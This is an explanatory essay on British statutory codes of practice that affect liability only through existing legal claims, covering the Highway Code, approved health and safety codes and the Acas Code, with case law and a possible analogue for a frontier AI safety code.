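# Codes of practice that take effect through existing legal claims, and their use for frontier AI safety

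## What does it mean for a code to work through existing legal claims?

A statutory code of practice is practical guidance that a minister or public body issues under an Act of Parliament, which also sets the guidance's legal effect. Some British codes of this kind create no new offence or right to sue. They have legal effect only within a claim or prosecution that could go ahead without them (the underlying claim), where a breach of the code can help to prove fault, shift the burden of proof or change the amount of compensation. The best known is the Highway Code, which sets out rules and advice for road users. Approved codes on workplace health and safety work in broadly the same way, as does the code on workplace discipline and grievances from the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (Acas), a public body that helps to settle employment disputes. Legislators could give similar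 effects to a frontier AI safety code, which would tell developers of the most capable AI models how to assess and reduce severe risks.

A driver who turns left without signalling breaches the Highway Code. On an empty road this has no legal consequence, because nobody has suffered harm they could sue over and a missed signal is not in itself an offence. If the car knocks down a cyclist, she can sue the driver for negligence. She could do that without the Highway Code, but she can also cite the breach as evidence that the driver was careless, which may win her a case she would otherwise have lost. The driver can use the code too, if she was ignoring it herself. In an appeal whose judgment The National Archives has published, counsel argued that three men were partly at fault for staying near their car on a flyover after a spillage, because under the Highway Code they should have moved somewhere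 safer.

The idea has confused people from early on. In 1938 an MP complained about a case at Chatham, in which a motorist had pulled out of a line of traffic, crossed the white line and had an accident. The court dismissed the charge on the ground that the Highway Code "is not law", and the MP wanted Parliament to make it law. The Minister of Transport replied that the existing Act already defined the code's status adequately (Hansard, 20 July 1938). He had seen only press reports, so the magistrates' real reasoning is uncertain. If the reports were right, though, the court was mistaken. The charge could succeed without the code being law, because it depended on whether the driving was bad, and the breach was some evidence that it was.

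### The stages of a claim

Liability is legal responsibility, which can be civil or criminal. Someone with civil liability must answer to whoever they wronged, usually by paying compensation, while someone with criminal liability can be prosecuted and punished. The same road accident can lead to both.

A civil claim needs a cause of action, the set of facts that entitles a person to sue. The cyclist's cause of action is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. Her claim has several stages, and a code can affect some of them much more easily than others.

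The cyclist must first show that the driver owed her a duty of care. This is rarely disputed, because drivers owe that duty to other road users. She must then show breach, meaning that the driver fell below the standard the duty sets. Such standards tend to be very general. For the offence of careless driving, for example, the Road Traffic Act 1988 measures a driver against "a competent and careful driver", without specifying how such a driver signals, judges gaps or changes lanes. A code can supply that detail. She must also show causation, meaning that the breach led to her injury. A code helps less here, because a rule about signalling cannot establish whether a signal would have made any difference. If she proves duty, breach and causation, the court sets the damages, which it may reduce if she was partly to blame. Lawyers call this apportionment.

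Every stage depends on proof. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the main concepts to its prosecutors in *Proving the offence*. Evidence is information that a party presents to persuade the court that a fact is true. The burden of proof determines which side must prove a fact, and the standard of proof determines how convincingly. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant need only show that her case is more likely than not to be true (the balance of probabilities). A presumption lets a court treat a fact as proved without sufficient direct evidence, unless the other side rebuts it. For example, HSE says a court will presume that a letter arrived if the sender addressed and posted it properly and it never came back.

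"Burden" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A party with the legal burden must prove the point or lose on it. A party with only an evidential burden must produce enough evidence to make the point a live issue, after which the other side may have to disprove it. The difference is large for a criminal defendant. HSE quotes Lord Steyn, a judge in the House of Lords, describing a transfer of the legal burden as "a far more drastic interference with the presumption of innocence". A code that moves a burden in a prosecution therefore needs more justification than one that only adds a document to the evidence.

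### The simplest wording

The clearest statutory example of the idea is section 207 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which deals with codes on industrial relations. Under that section, a person's failure to observe a code "shall not of itself render him liable to any proceedings". But the code is admissible in evidence, and when the tribunal decides a question in the case, it must take into account any provision of the code that appears relevant to that question.

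An employment tribunal, which hears claims between workers and employers, must take relevant provisions of the code into account, but it can find that an employer departed from the code and still decide the underlying claim in the employer's favour. It cannot disregard a relevant provision on the ground that the code is not law. Codes that Acas issues have this effect before employment tribunals and the Central Arbitration Committee, a body that decides certain disputes between unions and employers. Codes that a minister issues under the same Act also have it in the ordinary courts.

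The older wording for the Highway Code is a little looser. Section 45 of the Road Traffic Act 1930 allowed any party, in civil or criminal proceedings, to rely on a breach "as tending to establish or to negative any liability". It expressly ruled out criminal liability for a breach alone but did not do the same for civil liability, although it would make little sense to let a breach "tend" to establish civil liability if the breach alone were enough. Section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 keeps the formula almost word for word.

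### Three designs

British legislators have gone beyond admissibility in two directions, which gives three designs in all.

| Design | British example | Stage it touches | Whose breach counts | Discretion the court keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential effect | Highway Code, under the Road Traffic Act 1930 and now the 1988 Act | Mainly breach of duty | Either side's | Wide: the court decides how much weight the breach deserves |
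| Burden shift | Approved codes under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Proof, in prosecutions only | The defendant's | Narrow: once the prosecution proves a breach of a relevant provision, the court must treat the legal requirement as broken unless the defendant shows that it complied by equivalent means |
| Award adjustment | Acas Code, under the Employment Act 2008 | Amount | The employer's (award goes up) or the employee's (award goes down) | Wide, up to a limit of 25%: the tribunal decides whether the failure was unreasonable and whether a change would be just |

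"Equivalent means" are methods other than the one in the code that still satisfy the underlying legal duty. They matter most for the burden shift in section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, where the defendant can meet the burden by proving it used them. The award adjustment is in section 207A of the 1992 Act, which Parliament added through the Employment Act 2008 and which came into force on 6 April 2009. The adjustment does not affect who wins. The Acas Code also keeps its ordinary evidential effect under section 207, so it can affect both the decision on liability and the size of the award in the same case.

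All of these differ from a binding rule, and *The Highway Code* contains both kinds of provision. Its rules that use the words MUST or MUST NOT restate legal requirements found elsewhere, and a driver who disobeys them commits an offence that can bring a fine, penalty points or, in the most serious cases, prison. *The Highway Code* states that failure to follow its other rules, which use words such as "should", will not in itself cause a prosecution but may help to establish liability in court.

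The distinction between a statutory code and purely voluntary guidance is not sharp, because guidance with no statutory backing can still be used in court. HSE, for example, advises its prosecutors that they may introduce its own or an industry's guidance to answer a defence that a risk was unforeseeable. A statute can establish that the court should consider the document, and can attach a definite consequence to a breach. Without such a statute, a party has to persuade the court that the guidance reflects what a reasonable person would have done.

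A safe harbour, by contrast, protects a defendant who followed a code or standard from some or all liability. None of the British designs does this. Each attaches its special consequence to a failure to follow the code. A defendant who complied can offer that as evidence of care, but the court may still find fault. The closest British example is the Alkali Acts, which required factories to use "the best practicable means" of preventing offensive smoke and gases. The chief inspector published standards, and a factory that followed them was presumed to meet the requirement.

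### Why legislators preferred codes to detailed rules

The Highway Code came out of a bill that also abolished the speed limit for light motor cars. Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Transport, told the Commons that almost nobody, including MPs, obeyed the 20 mph limit. He said any fixed number would mislead drivers, since even five miles an hour could be dangerous with "some fool going round the corner on the wrong side". He thought good conduct ultimately depended less on law and repression than on education. Breaching the code would therefore not be an offence, but it would be "part of the evidence in the case" (Hansard, 18 February 1930).

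Five years later the Earl of Plymouth, presenting a revised code to the House of Lords for the government, explained the design more fully. He argued that rigid provisions can deal only with specific acts that are clearly dangerous, while avoiding accidents depends largely on common-sense precautions, and the law often could not punish each failure to take them. The code therefore had to be elastic enough to follow changing conditions, and Parliament had to keep control of its contents. It also needed some sanction, or it would "degenerate into mere pious expressions of opinion". Plymouth also claimed that a driver who caused an accident by disobeying the code had "a prima facie responsibility" for it (Hansard, 23 May 1935). That overstates the Act, because a court can still find no liability when a breach "tends to establish" it, and section 45 does not require the driver to disprove fault.

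The most developed argument for codes comes from workplace safety. In 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work, the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review safety laws that had been added piecemeal in response to particular accidents and industries. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that there were nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments, yet in five out of six accidents reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken a specific regulation.

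The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), usually known as the Robens Report, argued that a regulation prescribing an exact method is rigid and may soon become outdated as technology changes, but that leaving the method open creates uncertainty. The committee therefore proposed that acts and regulations state broad objectives wherever practicable, and that codes, which officials and industry could revise much faster, describe methods of meeting them. Codes could also set standards above a legal minimum. The committee wanted ministers to make no regulation until they had considered in detail whether a code would do instead.

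Speed was a large part of the case for codes. In recent years, regulations had taken an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen, which the committee called "manifestly absurd". This argument is weaker than it seems, because the Robens Report traced much of the delay to a cumbersome consultation procedure and also recommended simplifying that procedure, which would have narrowed the gap in speed between regulations and codes.

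The committee also did not show that codes prevented more accidents than regulations. Its best figures favoured regulation. Reported accidents at the machines covered by the Power Presses Regulations of 1965 fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, although the committee accepted that it could not demonstrate that the regulations caused the fall. It listed codes that it considered highly effective, including those on petroleum and on radiation in research and teaching, but gave no comparable figures for them. Its test for choosing between regulations and codes was fairly cautious. It said the choice should depend on whether the problem and the remedy could be described precisely and were unlikely to change, and on whether a satisfactory code already existed or somebody could produce one quickly.

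Codes still needed some legal force because the committee expected doubts about enforcement. It proposed that inspectors take approved codes into account when ordering improvements, and that the codes be admissible before tribunals, much as the Industrial Relations Code of Practice was at the time. Admissibility would only have made the codes usable as evidence. Parliament went further in 1974 and added the burden shift.

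One MP called replacing mandatory provisions with codes "one of the most controversial aspects" of the report (Hansard, 5 December 1972). Another feared that a well-meaning minister might replace an absolute safety duty with a code and unintentionally lower the standard (Hansard, 4 February 1975). The worry was reasonable, because a code is useful largely for leaving room to argue that other means are equivalent, which an absolute duty does not allow. The committee had insisted that it was "not advocating a slacker approach", and Ashton argues that Robens never used "voluntary" to mean optional, though Ashton accepts that people still dispute this fifty years later.

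Robens had wanted codes because rules were slow and rigid. The 2008 reform added a financial incentive to follow the Acas Code, which already had evidential effect. Before the reform, employment law contained mandatory dispute procedures, and tribunals had to raise or lower an award when an employer or employee failed to follow them. Parliament repealed that scheme and gave tribunals discretion to adjust awards for failure to follow the Code. The government's explanatory notes to the Employment Act 2008 describe the purpose as providing "an incentive to follow recommended practice".

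## How does the Highway Code affect who is liable for a road accident?

The Highway Code has the mildest effect of the three British examples. Its effect comes from section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*.

### The wording of section 38(7)

The sentence applies to a "failure on the part of a person to observe a provision" of the code. It does not distinguish between provisions, so breaching either a MUST rule or a "should" rule can be evidence. But it covers only failures, so the Act gives no special effect to following the code.

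Failing to follow the Highway Code does not "of itself" make anyone liable to criminal proceedings. A driver who does 40 mph in a 30 mph zone commits the offence of speeding, which would exist without the MUST rule that restates it. A driver who ignores a "should" rule faces prosecution only if the driving amounts to a separate offence, such as careless driving. Many rules are plain instructions that contain neither "must" nor "should". The Department for Transport classed these "do/do not" rules as advisory too, in its answers for Auto Express' *2022 Highway Code changes*. Hansard (1970) records that when an MP asked for a list of the penalties attached to each section of the code, the minister replied that there were none. That answer would still be correct today, even for the MUST rules, because the penalties belong to the laws behind them.

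"Any party" to civil or criminal proceedings may rely on a failure to follow the Highway Code, including a prosecutor, an injured claimant, a defendant, or people arguing only about who should pay. In *Pykett v Ebony Clement & Anor* (2011), a High Court case, a driver had crashed while overtaking, and her insurers had paid more than £2 million to a passenger paralysed in the crash. The insurers sought a contribution from the driver she had been trying to pass, alleging that he had sped up to keep her out. Mr Justice Coulson called the code a "good starting point" and quoted Rule 168, under which a driver being overtaken should keep a steady speed and slow down if necessary. The claim then depended on whether he had sped up at all, which could not be decided from the code.

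Finally, the failure may count as "tending to establish or negative" (disprove) a liability that is already in question. A driver's breach tends to establish the driver's liability, while a pedestrian's breach tends to disprove some or all of it. The Act leaves the court to decide how much weight to give the breach.

### When a breach makes no difference

In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), a woman was walking along a poorly lit street at night. Snow and slush covered the pavement, so she and her companion sometimes walked in the road near the gutter. A car hit her from behind. She was wearing dark clothes and had her back to the traffic, and Lord Justice Stephenson assumed that she had broken three of the Highway Code's rules for pedestrians.

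He still put no blame on her. He supposed that a perfect pedestrian would have crossed over whenever the pavement became uncomfortable and, if necessary, walked facing the traffic with a lamp. But the court had to decide what common sense required of this pedestrian, who had walked about 20 yards in a straight street with street lights. Even if she had been careless, he would not have found that her carelessness really contributed to the accident.

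*Powell* also established that a breach is only one circumstance among others. It creates no presumption of negligence and does not even call for an explanation. Lawyers sometimes describe it more strongly. Townsend and Standing (2021), in *RTAs and Vulnerable Road Users*, call a breach "prima facie evidence of negligence". This is correct if they mean that a breach is relevant evidence, but a driver in breach does not automatically lose if he cannot explain himself. Parliament shifted the burden of proof in that way for health and safety codes, but not for the Highway Code.

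The Court of Appeal's *DP & Anor v Bowyer* (2010) concerned a van driver, Mr Clark, who was overtaking a slowing car when its driver, Mr Bowyer, began a U-turn without signalling or looking. The vehicles collided and the van struck a woman on the pavement. To overtake, Clark had driven onto a hatched area in the middle of the road. The Highway Code told drivers not to enter such areas unless it was necessary and they could see it was safe. The court thought entering the area was reasonably necessary, so Clark had not breached the code, but added that a breach would not necessarily have made him negligent. The hatching dated from when the road had been a main route, and nobody had repainted it.

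Clark also admitted that he should have signalled before overtaking, but the trial judge held that this did not affect what happened and so did not matter to the claim. Both drivers already had convictions for careless driving, but she did not regard Clark's as binding because she had seen no real evidence of the magistrates' reasons. Bowyer was found wholly to blame.

A rule can also be relevant when nobody has strictly broken it. In the flyover case, the Court of Appeal's *Lac & Ors v Clayton* (2009), the defendant admitted causing the crash, which killed one of three men standing by their car. He argued that the men were partly at fault for not moving away. His counsel relied on the code's advice about motorway breakdowns and about moving uninjured people to safety after an accident, but the flyover was not a motorway and had only a narrow kerb instead of a hard shoulder.

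Lady Justice Smith accepted that courts can sensibly adapt the code's words to other situations. This did not help the defendant, because the code required no more than the reasonable care that the trial judge had already been considering. The men had been out of the car for only a minute or two, they were shaken, and there was no obviously safe place to go. The decision was fairly close, because Smith thought there probably was a safer spot further down the slope, and that calmer people might well have been negligent not to think about their safety.

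### When a breach reduces damages

A cyclist's breach of the code reduced her damages by 30% in McGeer v Macintosh (2017), which Townsend and Standing summarise. A lorry was waiting at traffic lights, straddling two lanes and indicating left. A car behind it hid the indicator from the cyclist, who rode up the lorry's left side and across its front as it turned. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding that the lorry driver was negligent because he had not checked his mirrors again after moving off. The cyclist had failed to heed Rule 73 of the code by riding downhill at some speed, unable to stop if the lorry made a sudden manoeuvre. The driver still bore the larger share of liability because a lorry can cause very serious injury.

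A driver's share of the blame can be much larger where the breach is deliberate. In *Pykett*, Coulson cited *Ogden v Barber* (2008), in which the driver being overtaken bore 80% of the blame because he had deliberately tried to stop the other car passing. He contrasted it with *Smith v Cribben* (1994), where the trial judge rejected the allegation of deliberate obstruction but still gave the overtaken driver 25% of the blame for not braking. The Court of Appeal removed that share because the driver was entitled to continue at the same speed.

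If the defendant proves that the claimant was careless and that the carelessness made a difference, the court reduces the claimant's damages by the amount it considers "just and equitable". In this apportionment, the court considers how much each side's conduct contributed to the harm and how blameworthy it was.

Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian who had ignored one of the code's rules, and her loss is £100,000. She receives the full amount if the court assigns her none of the blame, £85,000 if it assigns her 15%, and £75,000 if it assigns her 25%. The driver's side can therefore save up to £25,000 by proving her breach, but saves nothing if the breach was reasonable in the circumstances or did not contribute to her injury. In O'Driscoll v Bundred (2019), for example, a man crossing a side road at night was not wearing light or reflective clothing. He recovered in full, partly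 because the driver was not keeping a proper lookout and brighter clothes would have made no difference.

These percentages are matters of judgement, and judges can differ widely. In Baker v Willoughby (1969), a pedestrian had carelessly failed to see a speeding car. The trial judge put his share of the responsibility at 25%, the Court of Appeal raised it to 50%, and the House of Lords restored the 25%. On a £100,000 loss, the Court of Appeal's change would have reduced his award from £75,000 to £50,000.

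The code does not set any of these figures. A court usually gives one percentage for everything the claimant did wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of the cyclist's 30% in McGeer came from Rule 73. The court might have reached the same figure without the rule, since riding too fast to stop beside a lorry is careless even if no rule warns against it.

The code applies to claimants as well as defendants, but a breach usually has milder consequences for a claimant. It typically reduces their damages by a percentage, whereas a defendant's breach can help to create liability that would not otherwise exist. Courts are also reluctant to put most of the blame on a pedestrian. In Eagle v Chambers (2003), Lady Justice Hale referred to the "destructive disparity" between a car and a person, and said that a pedestrian would rarely be more responsible than a driver unless the pedestrian had suddenly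 moved into the car's path.

### Why following the code does not prove care

A driver can follow every relevant rule and still be negligent. Mondaq's *Recent pedestrian caselaw and an update to our vulnerable road users database* (2021) describes Parker v McClaren, in which a taxi travelling at 20 mph in a 30 mph zone on a Saturday night hit someone who ran out from a crowded pavement without looking. The driver was still liable, because the legal question was whether the speed was reasonable for the conditions, and with so many people on the pavement, the driver needed to take more care than the speed limit required.

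The same reasoning explains why the code is not a safe harbour. It sets rules for ordinary conditions on every kind of road and cannot allow for each crowded pavement or patch of diesel. If compliance were a complete defence, a driver would have no legal reason to slow down further when conditions were unusually dangerous.

Complying with the code can still help a driver. In *Bowyer*, the trial judge considered how she would have divided the blame if both drivers had been negligent. She thought it "not insignificant" that Clark had complied with three paragraphs of the code while Bowyer had done nothing that another paragraph advised. She treated this only as ordinary evidence of who had driven better.

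### The 2022 revision

In January 2022 the government made the first major revision to the Highway Code since 2007, according to Browne Jacobson's *Revisions to the Highway Code and potential impact on civil liability* (2022). The new version contains a hierarchy of road users, in which those who can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger to others. Under the new Rule H3, drivers should not cut across cyclists when turning or changing lanes. According to Which?'s *New 2022 Highway Code changes* (2022), they should wait for a safe gap in several situations, including when a cyclist is moving past slow or stationary traffic. Under the revised Rule 170, drivers turning into a road should give way to pedestrians who are crossing it or waiting to cross.

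The revision changed what counts as a breach of the Code but not the legal effect of a breach. Guildhall Chambers' *Updates to the Highway Code* (2022) stresses that section 38(7) did not change, that a breach still does not prove negligence, and that the absence of a breach does not absolve anyone. The changes mostly give cyclists and pedestrians more rules to cite. A cyclist in McGeer's position could now argue that the lorry driver broke Rule H3 by turning across her. Her own failure to allow for a turning lorry would still count against her, so the 30% reduction in her damages might shrink but would probably not disappear.

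Before the changes took effect, Townsend and Standing expected them to make direct breaches easier to point to without significantly altering how courts saw road users' responsibilities. That seems a fair prediction, since Hale's reasoning nearly twenty years earlier was much like the reasoning behind the hierarchy.

The amended Code has had a modest effect in the first reported results. In Atkinson v Kennedy (2024), a lorry ran over a child, causing life-changing injuries, and Judge Freedman found that the driver was not at fault. He accepted that the amended Rule 170 asks drivers to give way to people waiting to cross, but said that it "must be seen in context", and he did not treat it as mandatory every time a pedestrian is standing on the footpath. *Context is everything* (2024), the source for this account, was published by Keoghs, the firm that defended the claim, but the reasoning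 matches *Powell* in that the court remains free to depart from the rule despite its new wording.

Case law on the revision is building slowly because serious injury claims take years and courts look at the edition in force when the accident happened. The High Court case *Maina Kumari Rai v Advantage Insurance Company Limited (t/a Hastings Insurance)* (2026) concerned a car that hit the claimant, a pedestrian, while turning right in December 2021, a few weeks before the revision. Ms Justice Obi described Rule 170 as giving priority to pedestrians who had started to cross. The claimant argued that she had started to cross before the driver began to turn, but the evidence was too uncertain to establish where she was when she stepped off the kerb.

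The 2022 wording also covers a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, so less would depend on that moment. The driver would still need to have had a reasonable chance of seeing her. Obi accepted that this driver could not have seen the pedestrians until immediately before the impact, as they wore dark clothes against an unlit background.

Not knowing the new rules does not excuse a driver. According to 42BR's *Jessica Rose Gadsby v Julie Hayes*, a summary of a 2024 High Court case, courts assume that drivers know the code's principles. But Wards' *How will the new Highway Code rules affect you?* (2022) cites an AA poll in which a third of 13,700 drivers were unaware of the changes.

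### From drivers to self-driving vehicles

The government has proposed a new use for the Highway Code that does not depend on an accident. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Transport Secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test, which requires that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put ten draft principles out to consultation on 17 June 2026, the first of which is that self-driving vehicles should follow the Highway Code as well as traffic laws.

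The code's advisory rules have legal force for a human driver mainly after something has gone wrong, but they would matter before a self-driving vehicle was allowed on the road, because a poor record of following them could lead the minister to refuse authorisation. The rules would still matter after authorisation, because the minister must assess each year how far the national fleet's performance is consistent with the principles. The department also suggests that the regulator might consider the rules when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction. The regulated body that must ensure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test would be responsible for compliance.

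The department considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected this partly because small early fleets would produce too little data for statistically significant conclusions, and partly because collision figures arrive too late to help with authorisation. It chose instead to require safety equivalent to "careful and competent human drivers", almost the same phrase that the Road Traffic Act uses to define careless driving. Respondents to its earlier call for evidence did not clearly define that phrase, but they readily listed behaviours, including obeying the Highway Code. Examiners can test behaviours before a vehicle is on sale, and the agency that runs driving tests has already helped to adapt its examiners' framework for this purpose.

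The advisory rules were written for people who could use their judgement, which a court could review later if necessary, but engineers have to settle much of this in advance. For example, software that never entered a hatched area like the one in *Bowyer* could leave a vehicle stuck behind a parked car, but entering whenever it was convenient would defeat the purpose of the advice. The developer needs a workable way to decide in advance when entering is "necessary", whereas the Court of Appeal could decide this after the event, for one van on a particular morning.

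The draft does not resolve how strictly vehicles should follow such rules. It names the code separately from traffic laws, which suggests that advisory rules count, but its explanation mentions only road traffic laws, speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions. Another principle addresses the related problem that human drivers often break the rules. If developers use data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe, the data should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow traffic rules, so developers could not justify a vehicle ignoring the code by showing that most people do.

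Some of the leniency in the cases is also poorly suited to machines. The men in *Lac* escaped blame largely because they were shaken and had little time to think, and courts often reject a demanding standard as a "counsel of perfection". Software doesn't get shaken, and it can check every camera continuously. For similar reasons, some respondents wanted a higher standard than that of the careful human driver. The department kept the human standard as a minimum, arguing that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that a higher standard would go beyond a draft international regulation and delay deployment.

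The code's role is less clear if a self-driving vehicle injures someone and the victim sues. Section 38(7) refers to a failure "on the part of a person", which fits a driver much better than software. The victim might argue that the failure was the company's, because it designed the vehicle to drive that way. If that argument failed, she could still offer the code as ordinary evidence of how a careful driver behaves, but she could not rely on the Act.

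## How do approved health and safety codes shift the burden of proof?

In a workplace safety prosecution, an employer that departed from an approved code has to show that it met the legal requirement in some other way. This rule, in section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, leaves a court much less freedom than the Highway Code provision does.

### The steps in section 17

The prosecution first alleges that the defendant broke a legal requirement, either in the Act or in safety regulations. For example, regulations on hazardous substances require employers to control staff exposure adequately if they cannot reasonably prevent it. Section 17 applies only if an approved code for that requirement existed at the time of the alleged offence, so a code that HSE approves after an accident cannot shift the burden of proof in a prosecution over that accident.

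The court then decides which provisions of the code appear relevant to the requirement, and those provisions are admissible in evidence. The court has most of its discretion at this step, because a provision it considers irrelevant has no effect on the burden.

Next, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant failed to observe a relevant provision. If it succeeds, the matter to which the provision relates "shall be taken as proved unless the court is satisfied" that the defendant complied with the requirement by other means. In *Powell*, the Court of Appeal could excuse a pedestrian's breaches of the Highway Code because her behaviour was sensible in the circumstances. The word "shall" rules out that approach here, so a sympathetic explanation for ignoring the code helps a defendant only if it also shows that the defendant met the legal requirement.

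The defendant's last option is to prove that it complied with the law by other means, which need not be as protective as the code's. HSE tells its prosecutors that a defendant with a legal burden has to prove the point only on the balance of probabilities. Suppose a code recommends weekly checks on a ventilation system and an employer made them monthly. If the employer can show that monthly checks were enough to keep exposure adequately controlled, it has met its burden, even if weekly checks would have been somewhat safer.

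The court takes as proved only the matter to which the code's provision relates, and the prosecution must still prove the rest of the offence. For example, a failure to check ventilation does not prove that the defendant employed the people in the room, or that the room contained a hazardous substance.

HSE's notice on the legal status of approved codes tells employers that if they follow a code's advice they "will be doing enough to comply with the law" on the specific matters it covers. HSE says only that employers who follow its ordinary guidance will "normally" be doing enough. The assurance about codes is useful in practice because HSE brings many of the prosecutions. It is not a safe harbour, though, because the Act does not require a court to agree with HSE, and the assurance does not cover risks that the code leaves out.

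### A code provision in a real prosecution

Legionella bacteria grow in water systems, spread through vapour and can cause Legionnaires' disease, a serious form of pneumonia. An approved code has covered them since 1991. The fourth edition, HSE's *Legionnaires' disease* (2013), gives approved status to its advice on several subjects, including risk assessment, the scheme for controlling the bacteria and the role of the "responsible person" whom the employer appoints. The technical guidance is in a separate publication, so departing from it does not shift the burden under section 17.

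Faltec, a car parts manufacturer near Newcastle, had a water system with four cooling towers and 22 kilometres of pipework. Crimeline's *Faltec Europe Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* (2019), a summary of the company's appeal, describes two outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease between October 2014 and June 2015. Five people fell ill, including a nearby resident who did not work for the company. One victim spent ten days in intensive care in an induced coma.

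The code warned specifically about "dead legs", capped-off lengths of pipe in which bacteria can develop. Faltec's system had dead legs, and the company had no procedure to stop people adding more. It also had no written scheme setting out safe operating limits and the responsible person's duties. It had left chemical water treatment to a contractor, and the two employees who received the contractor's reports had limited training. HSE had warned the company about its pipework and water treatment in 2012 and 2013.

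Faltec pleaded guilty to breaching its general duties to employees and to the public, so the prosecution did not need section 17. Suppose HSE had charged Faltec with failing to control its employees' exposure adequately, and Faltec had contested the charge. The prosecution could have used section 17 by proving that Faltec had no written control scheme and arguing that the code's provisions on such schemes were relevant to whether control was adequate. If the court agreed, it would have had to treat the control as inadequate unless Faltec proved otherwise.

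A company with very experienced staff might have managed this by arguing that they knew the safe limits and what to do when a reading was wrong, and by producing test results to show that their routine worked. Faltec could not have done so, because the trial judge found that its staff lacked the training or experience to act without written guidance. Faltec also admitted that its contractor had not kept up an effective dosing regime, so it could not have claimed that chemicals made up for the dead legs.

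The code did affect the sentence. 2 Hare Court (2019), a barristers' chambers, lists it and the company's poor oversight of its contractor among the reasons for putting culpability at the top of the medium range. The Court of Appeal upheld that assessment but cut the fine for the outbreaks from £800,000 to £380,000 for reasons that had little to do with the code. Expert evidence put the risk of death at no more than 4 in 10,000 for people exposed to such an outbreak. The court considered this a medium likelihood of harm, whereas the trial judge had considered it high.

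### The separate burden in section 40

Many safety duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means an employer can leave out a precaution if its cost, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Section 40 of the same Act requires the defendant to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. Unlike the burden under section 17, this one applies whether or not a code exists.

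*R v. Squibb Group Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 2019) shows how a jury applies the reversed burden of proof. Squibb was a demolition contractor whose work at a London school disturbed asbestos. To convict Squibb of breaching its duty to its employees, the jury had to be sure that Squibb was an employer and that the work had exposed its employees to a health risk. Squibb disputed neither point. The jury then had to decide whether Squibb had proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it had done all that was reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. Squibb argued that it had reasonably relied on the main contractor's assurance that all the asbestos was gone. The prosecution replied that Squibb should have read the asbestos survey, because its caveats would have revealed that the survey was inadequate.

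The jury convicted Squibb of failing to protect its employees but acquitted it of failing to protect everyone else at the school. The Court of Appeal found the split verdict surprising but rational. The people knocking down the walls had by far the heaviest exposure, so Squibb could reasonably be expected to do more for them. It had also sealed off the area with plastic sheeting and worked during the school holidays. The acquittal shows that a defendant can meet the burden of proof in section 40 even when people have clearly been exposed to a risk.

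Section 17 has a limited effect in cases like this because it covers only matters that "it is necessary for the prosecution to prove". The defendant already has the burden of proving that further precautions were not reasonably practicable, so a breach of a code cannot shift that burden. The prosecution also has little else to prove under the general duties. In 2008 the House of Lords held that the prosecution need only show that the employer had not achieved the result the Act requires, without identifying specific breaches of duty, according to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a summary from a London solicitors' association. The defendant must still have fair notice of the case against it.

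The burden shift in section 17 therefore matters most for requirements that are vague but do not depend on reasonable practicability, such as a duty to control something "adequately". Under the general duties, an approved code is mainly useful as evidence of what an employer could reasonably have done. Prosecutors still need such evidence despite section 40. HSE advises them to show during their own case which precautions were reasonably practicable, because they may not be able to do so after it closes.

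### The presumption of innocence

Both sections allow a court to convict someone even if it has a reasonable doubt about part of the case. R v Davies (2002), which concerned section 40, is the leading decision on whether this is fair. Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing digger crushed one of his subcontractors to death. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove he could not reasonably have done more to make the reversing safe, and the jury convicted him.

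Davies argued that section 40 was incompatible with the presumption of innocence in Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal accepted that the section made "some inroad" into the presumption, since a defendant "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists". The state therefore had to justify the burden as necessary and proportionate.

The court thought that it was. It reasoned that people who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept its controls, and that employers usually know what precautions they took and why. If a defendant only had to raise the issue, the trial would become an argument about what the regulator thought should have happened, and in the most complicated cases the defendant might be the only one with the relevant expertise. The court also noted that Davies did not face prison. It stressed in *Davies v Health and Safety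 Executive* that what the prosecution must prove first "is not a formality", because there can be a real dispute about whether the defendant owed the duty or breached the safety standard.

In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a nursing home company and one of its directors challenged *Davies* in the Court of Appeal. A resident had died of burns after scalding water entered her bath. The prosecution said the valve meant to regulate the temperature was the wrong type, defective and unserviced. Before trial, the defendants asked for a ruling that section 40 gave them only an evidential burden, which would have required the prosecution to disprove their case.

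Their main argument was that reasonable practicability is part of the offence, not a separate defence. Parliament made it an offence to fail to do what was reasonably practicable, when it could have created an absolute duty with a defence attached. A defendant who had to prove it had done what was reasonably practicable therefore had to disprove part of the crime. They also said that the distinction between "regulatory" and "truly criminal" offences was arbitrary, and that the practical case for putting the burden on the defendant had weakened, because HSE had strong powers of investigation and both sides called experts in almost every prosecution. They pointed out that prosecutors have to prove dangerous driving in the ordinary way, although a great many people are injured on the roads.

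The court refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords had expressly approved Davies in Chargot and that approval was binding. The director had argued that Davies was out of date because a 2008 Act had since introduced prison sentences of up to two years, but the House of Lords already had that change before it when it approved Davies.

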